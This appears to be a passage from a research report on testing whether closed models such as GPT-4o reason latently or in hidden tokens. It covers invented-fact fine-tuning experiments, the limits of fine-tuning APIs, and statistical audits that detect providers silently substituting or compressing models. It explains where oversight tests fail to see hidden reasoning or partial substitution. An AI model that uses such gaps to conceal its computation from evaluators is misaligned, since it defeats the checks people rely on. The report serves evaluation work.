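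450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 examples

The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and two closed ones, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. In the test, they included 20 solved examples in each prompt and used a system message to request only the answer. They also checked that correct answers did not mention the spouse, because mentioning the spouse would have been a written reasoning step.

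All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they scored at chance.

Storing facts in the wrong order of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, giving a score near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tested the idea directly by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy without written reasoning stayed at chance.

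They then tried rewarding Llama during training for representing the spouse in its activations at the tenth of its 32 layers. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop score did not improve.

### What GPT-4o's failure implies

GPT-4o's failure is evidence against hidden reasoning as well as latent reasoning. The model could answer these questions when it wrote one short sentence first, so if it had been writing such a sentence in hidden text, it should have scored above chance in the no-reasoning condition.

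If hidden reasoning happens on a share h of requests and works as well as visible reasoning, which is right a share w of the time, the expected score is h × w, ignoring lucky guesses. If w is 60% and h is 10%, the model should get 6% of the 243 questions right, or about 15. If it gets none right, the 95% upper limit on its true score is about 3/243, or 1.2%, so h is probably no more than 1.2% / 60% = 2%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that even occasional hidden reasoning would be hard to miss in a test of this size.

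The test could not detect every kind of extra computation. Web search could not have found invented facts, so the test cannot show whether a server used it. Repeated sampling would also have gone undetected, because a majority vote among random guesses is still a guess. Hidden text that did not contain the intermediate step would not have helped the model answer, so the test would have missed that too.

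The null result also applies to a particular version of GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned the August 2024 snapshot on data that included thousands of questions with direct answers, which might have removed any habit GPT-4o had of writing hidden reasoning. OpenAI could also run fine-tuned models differently from its standard ones. In a separate comparison on real facts, Balesni and colleagues used an earlier GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, so the null result does not apply directly to those scores. It makes hidden reasoning less likely in the "Imagine" example but does not rule it out, and it provides little evidence about later models.

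A success would have been harder to interpret. If GPT-4o had answered the held-out questions correctly, it might have combined the facts in its activations or in hidden text, and the replies would have looked the same either way. Using invented facts rules out recall as an explanation for a closed model's success, but it doesn't rule out reasoning in hidden text.

The experiment will soon be difficult to repeat on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, only organisations that had recently used a fine-tuned model could start fine-tuning jobs after July 2026, and they will lose that access on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will shut down with the original model eight days later. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the method only for three models from the GPT-4.1 family, so testers cannot use it to teach invented facts to GPT-6 Astra.

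### What a fine-tuning API leaves unknown

Testers who fine-tune an open-weight model know how each example changed the weights, but with a closed model they upload a file of examples and receive only the name of a new model.

In a footnote, Balesni and colleagues point out an odd result: GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini on two-hop questions with written reasoning. They suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning may teach GPT-4o new facts less flexibly, and cite an earlier study that found this. In that study, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, fine-tuned the same two snapshots on 150 questions about 25 invented people with names such as Falekefud Rabajevu. They then asked the same questions in different words:

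| Questions about invented people | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training | 100% | 91% |
| New wording | 89% | 19% |

GPT-4o had memorised most of the answers but usually could not give them when the wording changed. The fine-tuning process is a more likely cause than the model itself, because it would be strange for the larger model to be worse at learning facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained through Google's service, got no more than 5% of the original questions right and mostly replied that they knew of no such person. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to decline such questions.

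They also asked questions that need two facts, such as which of two invented people is heavier. Fine-tuning did not significantly improve any model's score on these. GPT-4o rose from 34% to 39%, and GPT-4o mini fell from 37% to 30%, although the mini model had learned most of the single facts well. These scores are below the 50% or so that guessing yes or no should get, so something other than a failure to combine facts was probably involved.

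Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose whether its fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Microsoft uses LoRA in its own cloud service, which offers the same GPT-4o snapshot, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, but this does not show what OpenAI does. If OpenAI does use LoRA, a failure to combine invented facts might be partly due to how little of the model the training could change.

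The settings are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes three that users can change: the number of passes through the data, the batch size (the number of examples per update), and a learning rate multiplier, which controls how much each update changes the weights. Balesni and colleagues used one pass, a batch size of 45 and a multiplier of 6 for both GPT models. With 68,580 examples, that makes about 1,524 updates. They trained Llama and Qwen in batches of 16, which makes about 4,286.

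Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large those updates were, because the multiplier applies to a base rate that OpenAI does not publish. Microsoft says its multiplier applies to the learning rate from pretraining, and recommends values from 0.02 to 0.2. A value of 6 would be 30 to 300 times higher than those, but the two companies may not use the same scale. If the base rate also differs between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, identical settings would have trained them differently.

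Outsiders also cannot check whether the service used every example as submitted. OpenAI says it cuts off examples over a length limit, but these questions were too short to be affected. After training, it tests the new model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers fail. OpenAI does not say in its guides whether it also removes or changes individual examples before training. Facts about marriages and birthplaces are unlikely to trigger a safety filter, but invented facts about dangerous chemicals might.

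A tester can check some of this from the outside by asking about each fact in new wording and by testing the two-hop questions with written reasoning. If the model fails these checks, its failure without written reasoning means little. GPT-4o did well enough with written reasoning to make its failure without it informative, but that failure would be more informative if GPT-4o had done as well as GPT-4o mini with written reasoning.

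### Settings in which a model combined facts

Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts appeared together. When Balesni and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with both facts about a triplet in the same training document, Llama answered some of the held-out questions without written reasoning. It also answered some when they skipped the fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with those of ten other triplets.

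The training result may involve little reasoning, because a model can learn to link Russ and Showing directly from documents that mention both, as with "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers put a few sentences about Russ's and Hay's height and hobbies between the two facts. It fell but stayed above chance with facts about three other triplets in between, and fell to chance with ten.

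The clearest evidence of latent reasoning comes from questions that require combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked when that person's favourite language was released, or who created it. Llama already knew about Scala, but neither pretraining nor fine-tuning had linked this person to the answer, so it had to combine the two facts.

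The tests used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, covering 63 types of question. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. If it knew the real fact for every question it got right, it combined the invented and real facts in about 31% (0.20 / 0.65) of the cases where it knew both.

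Llama might have raised its score by guessing common answers. To check, the researchers compared the probability it gave to the correct answers with the probability it gave to answers shuffled between questions, and the correct answers were clearly more likely. A surname can still hint at a person's birthplace, though not at their favourite programming language. In another of the paper's examples, Hassan-Virtanen is born in Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname.

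| How the model learned the two facts | Models tested | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Llama 3 8B | Some success |
| Both invented, listed in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Some success |
| First invented, second from pretraining | Llama 3 8B | About 20% correct |

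Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. Their result with one invented fact and one real fact justifies this conclusion for Llama 3 8B, because they ran the model themselves and it wrote no hidden text. The paper doesn't prove that GPT-4o can do the same, since its only controlled result for GPT-4o is a failure.

### Why facts from pretraining may behave differently

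Llama succeeded with half-invented questions, so a general inability to combine facts does not explain its failure with fully invented ones. Balesni and colleagues found the difference surprising and did not explain it, but they suggest that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer when it learns whom Russ married, whereas it must use "Hay" to start a new lookup when it answers the two-hop question. The internal representation learned for producing the answer may not work for starting the lookup.

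A later experiment supports a version of this idea. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 symbols. For 95% of the facts, the training data also contained two-hop questions built from them. The model saw the remaining 5% only as single facts. It then had to answer new two-hop questions:

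| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Also seen in two-hop questions | Also seen in two-hop questions | Perfect |
| Seen only alone | Also seen in two-hop questions | Improved late in training |
| Also seen in two-hop questions | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

Whether the model could succeed depended only on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues found that the lower layers identified the middle item correctly even when the final answer was wrong. Their explanation is that when a model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to turn it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact themselves, as a two-hop question requires. When the researchers trained the upper layers further to look up these facts from internal representations, the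 failing groups improved substantially.

This would account for both of Llama's results. In the fully invented test, Llama had seen the second fact, Hay's birthplace, only in isolation. In the half-invented test, the second fact was about something real, such as Scala, and pretraining had probably included many sentences that required Llama to combine such facts with others. If this explanation is right, a model should fail when only the second fact is invented. A tester could check this by teaching a model an invented locker number for John Lennon and asking for the locker number of the performer of "Imagine". Balesni and colleagues always invented the first fact, so their experiments don't fully support their summary that one natural fact is enough.

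The small transformer may be a poor guide to models like GPT-4o. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls it an open question whether findings from toy models hold for large models trained on natural text. Fine-tuned and pretrained facts are similar in some ways. For example, Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", whether it learns the fact in fine-tuning or pretraining.

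Pretraining does not guarantee the ability either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about the birth year of one of these other people. All the facts were in the prompt, so the models did not have to remember them. The best models answered about 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three possible answers. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

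A failure on fine-tuned facts is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a model can do with facts from pretraining.

### What open-weight models add

Testers run open-weight models themselves, so there is no undeclared computation. They can also obtain the probability of any answer they choose, even one that the model would never give.

Researchers usually express this probability as a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers. A model that considers them all equally likely gives the correct one a probability of 1%, so its loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If another model gives the correct answer 5% but always gives some wrong answer 10%, its loss is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. A test that counts only correct answers would give both models low scores, even though the second has learned something.

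When ten other triplets separated the two facts in its training documents, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was at chance, but its loss was better than chance. For fully invented facts in separate documents, the loss for Llama and Qwen was almost the same as for shuffled answers, so these models had learned practically nothing about the two-hop answers. Balesni and colleagues could not calculate this loss for GPT-4o, so they could not rule out a slight preference for the right answers that never showed in its replies.

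Open weights also let researchers look for the middle step inside the model. A common method is the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. If "John Lennon" becomes likely partway through the layers and "Yoko Ono" later, the model may have used Lennon as the middle step. But the name could be present without affecting the answer, so researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

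*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) combines both kinds of evidence. For questions with up to four hops, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each intermediate item in a model's activations. They also compared pairs of questions that differed in only one intermediate item to measure how much that item affected the answer. They concluded that the models looked up one item after another in successive layers.

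*Back Attention* (2025) reports that models may fail because they identify the middle item too late for the remaining layers to use it. Adding a mechanism that lets lower layers use results from higher ones raised accuracy for four language models across five reasoning datasets. This suggests that layer order does limit some models, even though correcting it did not help Llama with invented facts.

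The middle item in a two-hop question is not always detectable before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined correct answers from two open-weight models, GPT-J and Llama 3. In GPT-J, at the last token of the subject (the equivalent of "Imagine"), the final answer could be detected from layer 3.8 on average, slightly before the middle item at 4.4. At the last token of the question, the middle item came first, as expected, at 7.8, and the final answer followed at 8.4. So even with full access to a model, it can be difficult to tell whether a particular correct answer came from two successive lookups.

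Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found latent reasoning in mathematics. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, they tested three open-weight models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They cut off each model's written reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. On school mathematics problems in English and several other widely used languages, the models answered about 20% correctly with no written reasoning.

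To summarise the results, they calculated a latent reasoning score:

score = ∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

Here r is the fraction of the reasoning that the model could see, a(r) is its accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that the visible reasoning already contained. A model scores highly if it often gives the right answer before writing it down. For English problems, the scores were:

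| Model | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The larger model did better, but neither could do much of the competition mathematics in its activations. The score can overstate latent reasoning because it counts an answer that the model has not yet written, even if the model has already written most of the working. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the models had memorised some of the problems. Open weights do not reveal the training data, so testers still need invented facts or the contamination checks described earlier.

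### From an open model to a closed one

An experiment on Llama 3 8B can show that a 32-layer transformer is able to combine two facts without written reasoning. We can infer only by analogy that GPT-4o does so when someone asks about "Imagine", because the two models differ in size and training, and probably in design, and outsiders cannot measure most of these differences.

Some evidence supports the analogy. Llama, Qwen and both GPT models all failed in the same way on fully invented facts, so they may share the same weakness. GPT-4o is also much stronger than Llama 3 8B in most respects, so it can plausibly do what Llama can. But a stronger model is not always better at this task. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on two-step questions.

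Failures in open-weight models are even harder to generalize to closed models, because a closed model might have a design that avoids them. Zhang and colleagues changed their small transformer so that activations passed through the same layers twice. Its accuracy on questions that combined two facts, each of which had appeared only on its own in training, rose from near chance to 84%. If a provider used this looped design without disclosing it, the failures of ordinary open-weight models would reveal little about the provider's model.

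Testers can strengthen the analogy by giving the same questions to several open-weight models of different sizes and families, under the same no-reasoning condition as the closed model. Suppose a closed model scores 25% on half-invented questions with the first fact in the prompt, and open-weight models score between 15% and 30%. Latent reasoning would then be enough to explain the closed model's score, although a little hidden text could still have contributed. If the closed model scored 90%, the tester could not determine from the comparison whether it was much better at latent reasoning or had written out the middle step in hidden text.

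## Checking that the same model answered every time

Most of the checks so far compare two sets of answers, such as answers with and without written reasoning, or answers to published and new questions, and assume that the same model produced both. Putting "gpt-4o" in every request does not guarantee this, because a provider can change what the name refers to, how it runs the model, or which model answers.

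### Aliases and snapshots

A dated OpenAI model name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", refers to a snapshot, a version that OpenAI says it keeps fixed. An undated name, such as "gpt-4o", is an alias that OpenAI can point to any snapshot. According to a list that a user posted in an OpenAI forum thread, *Deprecation notice*, "gpt-4o" points to the August 2024 snapshot, although there is a newer one from November. GPT-4o also had a May 2024 snapshot, so the alias must have pointed to something else before August.

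If an alias switches to a new snapshot during an experiment, it can create a false difference between conditions. Suppose a tester collects direct answers one week and answers with written reasoning the next, and the alias switches in between. If the old snapshot would have scored 50% in either condition and the new one 58%, the tester would wrongly conclude that written reasoning adds eight points.

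Dated snapshots avoid this problem, but only while the provider keeps them available. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and a deprecated model works only until its shutdown date. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* reports that OpenAI will remove six snapshots from its API on 11 December 2026, including gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16. Requests that name them will then return an error, so nobody will be able to use OpenAI's API to replicate a published score that came from gpt-5-2025-08-07. Microsoft's Azure service has its own retirement dates and may offer some of these models for longer.

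Some hosts keep an old model name working but serve a different model under it, so no error alerts the tester. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Together AI announced this in its changelog, but a program using the old name would have kept running normally. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report detecting the switch while monitoring 53 endpoints (each one model at one host), eight of which changed within 23 days.

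### Compressed weights and substituted models

Some hosts compress a model's weights, for example from 16 bits per number to 8. This usually has little effect on benchmark scores. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original. But on a harder mathematics benchmark, Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. If only one of two test conditions ran on compressed weights, a drop of that size could be mistaken for a real difference between them.

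Resellers sometimes appear to serve a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to closed models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting method, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model.

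At two services, the model labeled "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. At two services, the model labeled "DeepSeek-Reasoner" resembled DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before it answers. A researcher who used one of these services to compare the two DeepSeek models might have compared DeepSeek-Chat with itself and concluded that hidden reasoning makes no difference.

Some of the 11 mismatches may be errors. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini matched the more expensive GPT-5, a substitution that wouldn't save the provider money. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the method on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged only 3% of cases where the endpoint served the advertised model, so errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

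Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect substitution. One service's "GPT-4o mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 42.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scores 14.4%. A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the right score. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

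Commercial gateways can have similar problems. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 24 models from their structured answers to 55 questions. The GPT-4o classifier recognised 98.2% of replies from OpenAI's API, but 46.9% to 95.3% of those from ten gateways. The GPT-5 classifier recognised only 13.1% of replies from one gateway. Gateways could also have lowered these figures by changing the prompts or cutting off the replies, so the figures do not measure model substitution directly.

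Even occasional substitution can distort a score. If a model gets 60% of a tester's questions right, and a gateway sends a fifth of the requests to another model that gets only 30% right, the measured score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.

### Model Equality Testing

A tester with a trusted copy of a model can't verify an endpoint by setting the temperature to 0 and checking for identical answers. Differences in hardware and software can change a token, and every later token may then change too. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies.

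In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) statistically compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the endpoint and one from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights on the tester's own machine. They used 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages as prompts and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. They set the temperature to 1 and collected about ten continuations per prompt from each source, or about 250 from each.

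The tester then computes a distance between the two sets. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the share of positions at which they have the same token. If R is the average similarity between two reference answers, E the average between two endpoint answers, and M the average between one of each, then

distance = R + E − 2M

Suppose R is 0.20, E is 0.24 and M is 0.16. The distance is 0.20 + 0.24 − 0.32 = 0.12. If the endpoint and the reference were the same model, all three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero.

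The tester uses a permutation test to check whether a distance of 0.12 could be due to chance. The tester pools all the answers to each prompt, divides them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and computes the distance again, repeating this many times. If 12 of 999 random divisions give a distance of at least 0.12, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.013. A distance this large would be unusual if both sets came from the same model.

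In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had either compressed or watermarked by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It detected every switch to a model from another family and about 75% of switches between some closely related Llama models.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies. Eleven differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These results do not prove that any company substituted a model, because compression, watermarking or a mistake in the sampling settings could also change the text.

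The test's result applies only to the prompts the tester uses. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and found no significant difference on competition mathematics, although the same endpoints did badly on the medical questions. A tester who wants to measure two-hop reasoning should therefore include two-hop questions in the test.

### When only some requests get a different model

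A provider that sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from Llama 70B models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, it detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from it.

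Mixtures can also arise by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send an API 100 ordinary user questions. They ask each only once, because repetition might alert a dishonest provider to the audit. They also generate 100 answers to each question with their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how far down its tokens tend to be in the copy's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and rank the API's answer against the 100 local ones. An answer that scores higher than 73 of them has a rank of 0.73. If the two models are the same, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 1, the API's answers use tokens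 that are less likely under the local copy than those in the copy's own answers.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often each test detected a substitution, averaged over every rate from 0% to 100% of requests. Both tests used 100 API requests:

| Substitute | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, compressed to 4 bits | 39% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B, compressed to 4 bits | 59% | 50% |
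| Llama 3.2 3B, compressed to 4 bits | 64% | 63% |
| The same three models, compressed to 8 bits | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 86–90% | 75–82% |

The rank test is usually better than Model Equality Testing, but neither reliably detects 8-bit compression. The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial differences in formatting. One host left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted the text by one character, and Model Equality Testing flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the host 21% of the time.

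Honest hosts differ in more important ways too. They choose their own default temperature, discourage repetition to different degrees, or add a system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. They use their own copy of the model to calculate how surprising each reply is compared with what the model would normally write:

z = Σ(s − h) / √Σv

Here, s is the surprise of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), and h and v are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted distribution at that point. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate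 configurations and chose a number that each would exceed at most 5% of the time.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with 200 requests per audit. The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When 10% of the replies came from another model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. They also adapted the rank test and Model Equality Testing to allow for the same range of configurations, and neither detected any of the 10% substitutions in the settings they compared. Both would probably detect more with their original thresholds, but would then give more false alarms on honest hosts.

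The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. With short Qwen replies, more than seven of the 200 had to stand out, and at a 10% substitution rate only about 20 came from the substitute. The test detected the older Qwen3.6-27B 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. With long replies from the copy on Qwen's own platform, it detected the older version at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from that version. In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, the test also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt.

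### Testing a closed model against its earlier self

Both newer tests need the model's weights, and Model Equality Testing needs answers from a source the tester trusts. If a reseller offers GPT-4o, OpenAI's API can provide those answers. But outsiders have no independent copy of GPT-4o to check OpenAI's own API against.

Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API with itself at an earlier date. This can reveal that the model changed, but not which model the API served at first. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used a similar approach on 189 endpoints. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages from successive 24-hour periods. In experiments on open-weight models, this method could often detect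 a single step of fine-tuning.

Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which they tracked from June to December 2025. They found one on Azure's GPT-4o. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new software. The researchers contacted four hosts about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and the other two would not discuss them.

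Chauvin and colleagues developed a text-only test that is cheaper than earlier ones and works on APIs that don't return log probabilities. They look for prompts where two first tokens are so close to tied that the model's choice varies between runs, even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model then gives the same first token each time. If the two tokens are equally likely, three replies to one prompt will all start with the same token a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five monitored prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so if it does happen, the model has probably changed.

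Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. The method needs a low temperature and a visible first token, so it suits GPT-4o better than OpenAI's reasoning models, which don't accept a temperature setting and hide the start of their output. The researchers couldn't use it on two endpoints that hid their reasoning.

None of these comparisons can rule out hidden reasoning that was there all along. If GPT-4o wrote "The performer is John Lennon" in hidden text in June and again in December, its answers would look the same on both dates. The stable results for "x" are good evidence that OpenAI did not change how the snapshot answered that prompt, but they don't show what its servers do with a question about "Imagine".

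Log probabilities can sometimes provide more direct evidence of whether a model wrote the answer in hidden text before responding. Suppose that GPT-4o gives "Yoko" a probability of about 60% every time a tester asks the question. If the model had already written the answer in hidden text, the probability would usually be close to 0% or 100%, so a steady 60% would be evidence against this. A steady 99% would tell the tester little, because a model that knows the answer without writing it out first would produce the same result.

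### A routine for keeping the comparison fair

The tester should call the provider directly, use a dated snapshot, and set every available option explicitly, since defaults can change without a new model name, as they did in Claude Code. The tester should also check the snapshot's shutdown date first, to confirm there will be time to repeat the experiment.

Next, the tester mixes the conditions by sending the direct-answer and written-reasoning requests for each question one after the other, in random order and in separate conversations. If the alias in the earlier example switched to a different model halfway through such an experiment, both conditions would score about 54% and the false eight-point difference would disappear. Mixing does not help if the provider treats the two conditions differently, for instance by sending longer prompts to another model.

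The tester also needs a fixed set of prompts to run at the start and end of the experiment, some of which should have the same format as the real questions. Twenty-five prompts with ten replies each, at temperature 1 where the API allows it, are enough for Model Equality Testing, with the first batch as the reference. Running the set twice on the first day, a few hours apart, shows how much the replies vary when nothing is supposed to have changed. If those two batches already differ significantly, a difference at the end is only weak evidence that the model changed.

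Comparing the text of the replies is more sensitive than comparing scores. If a model gets about 60% of 200 repeated questions right, the standard error of the difference between two runs is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The score would have to change by almost ten points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Because both runs use the same questions, the tester can detect somewhat smaller changes by comparing the results question by question, but could still easily miss small ones.

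The tester should save every raw response with its time, the full request and all the metadata. OpenAI's metadata can include a system fingerprint, a code that usually changes when the underlying model does. In 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues saw one fingerprint on OpenAI's API but four on one of the gateways. That gateway reused 4% of the input from its cache, compared with 49% at OpenAI, which is another possible sign of switching between models. A gateway's operator can put anything in these fields, so they can help reveal accidental switches but can't rule out deception.

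Saved replies can also be useful after the model is gone. Once OpenAI has shut down its last GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027, nobody will be able to collect new reference answers from its API. Anyone who has published results on GPT-4o could release the prompts they repeated and all the replies, so that others can compare them with replies from a copy on Azure or elsewhere.

The tester should run the whole experiment again on another day, because a model that passes these checks once may change later. If the repeated prompts show a change, the tester should report the two days' results separately instead of averaging them. If they show no change but the scores still differ by more than chance would explain, the provider may have changed something that affects only the real questions. The tester could help check this by adding some of those questions to the repeated set and running it again.

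## What developers can disclose and how it can be verified

OpenAI runs GPT-4o's servers, so it can find out whether the model writes hidden text before it answers the question about "Imagine". Outside testers can only gather evidence for or against this. Developers could also resolve most of the other confounds from their own records, if they were willing to disclose what the records contain and others could check it.

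### Six disclosures

Six disclosures would remove most of the uncertainty. The costs are rough judgements:

| Disclosure | Confound it removes | Cost to the developer | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens generated for a request, including hidden ones | Hidden reasoning | Almost nothing for a count; the text could help competitors copy the model | An evaluator with the raw reasoning and server logs |
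| The full prompt the model received | Added dates and instructions | Low, unless the text describes safeguards | An evaluator with server logs |
| Any routing, tools or parallel sampling | Work by other models, web searches or repeated attempts | Low for a yes or no; higher for the details | An evaluator with server logs and records of computing use |
| A fixed identifier computed from the weights | A change of model during the test | Almost nothing | Anyone can compare identifiers, but linking one to a reply takes a proof or trusted hardware |
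| Any architecture that reasons without tokens | Extra serial steps from loops or fed-back activations | Low for a yes or no; high for the design | An evaluator who can inspect the model |
| Whether training covered the test, or direct answers to similar problems | Contamination and targeted training | Staff time; some risk of exposing the mix of data | An evaluator who can search the training data |

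Suppose OpenAI sent the reply "Yoko Ono" with a record that gave the exact prompt and stated that an ordinary transformer had generated only three tokens, in a single run and without tools. If the record was accurate, the tester could rule out hidden reasoning for that reply. But no developer could plausibly promise that its training data contained no documents linking Ono to the song, so testers would still need to use invented or unfamiliar facts.

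A statement that the developer removed a benchmark from its training data is too vague. It would be more useful to know how the developer searched, how many matches it found, and whether it trained the model on similar questions followed directly by their answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists controlled querying of datasets as one form of access. An evaluator could submit the test questions and get the number of matches without downloading any data.

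Verification matters even when the developer is honest, as the ZebraLogic questions left in Olmo 3's training data showed.

Developers already publish some of this information. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, and Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. A tester therefore knows that Opus 5.5 can't be tested without reasoning, and that answers to cybersecurity questions may come from Opus 4.8. To tell which model produced a particular answer, the tester would also need a record of which model handled each request.

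### What METR has obtained

Much of the public evidence about what evaluators can get from developers comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations since 2023, most of them in partnership with the developer, including one of GPT-4o in August 2024. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them.

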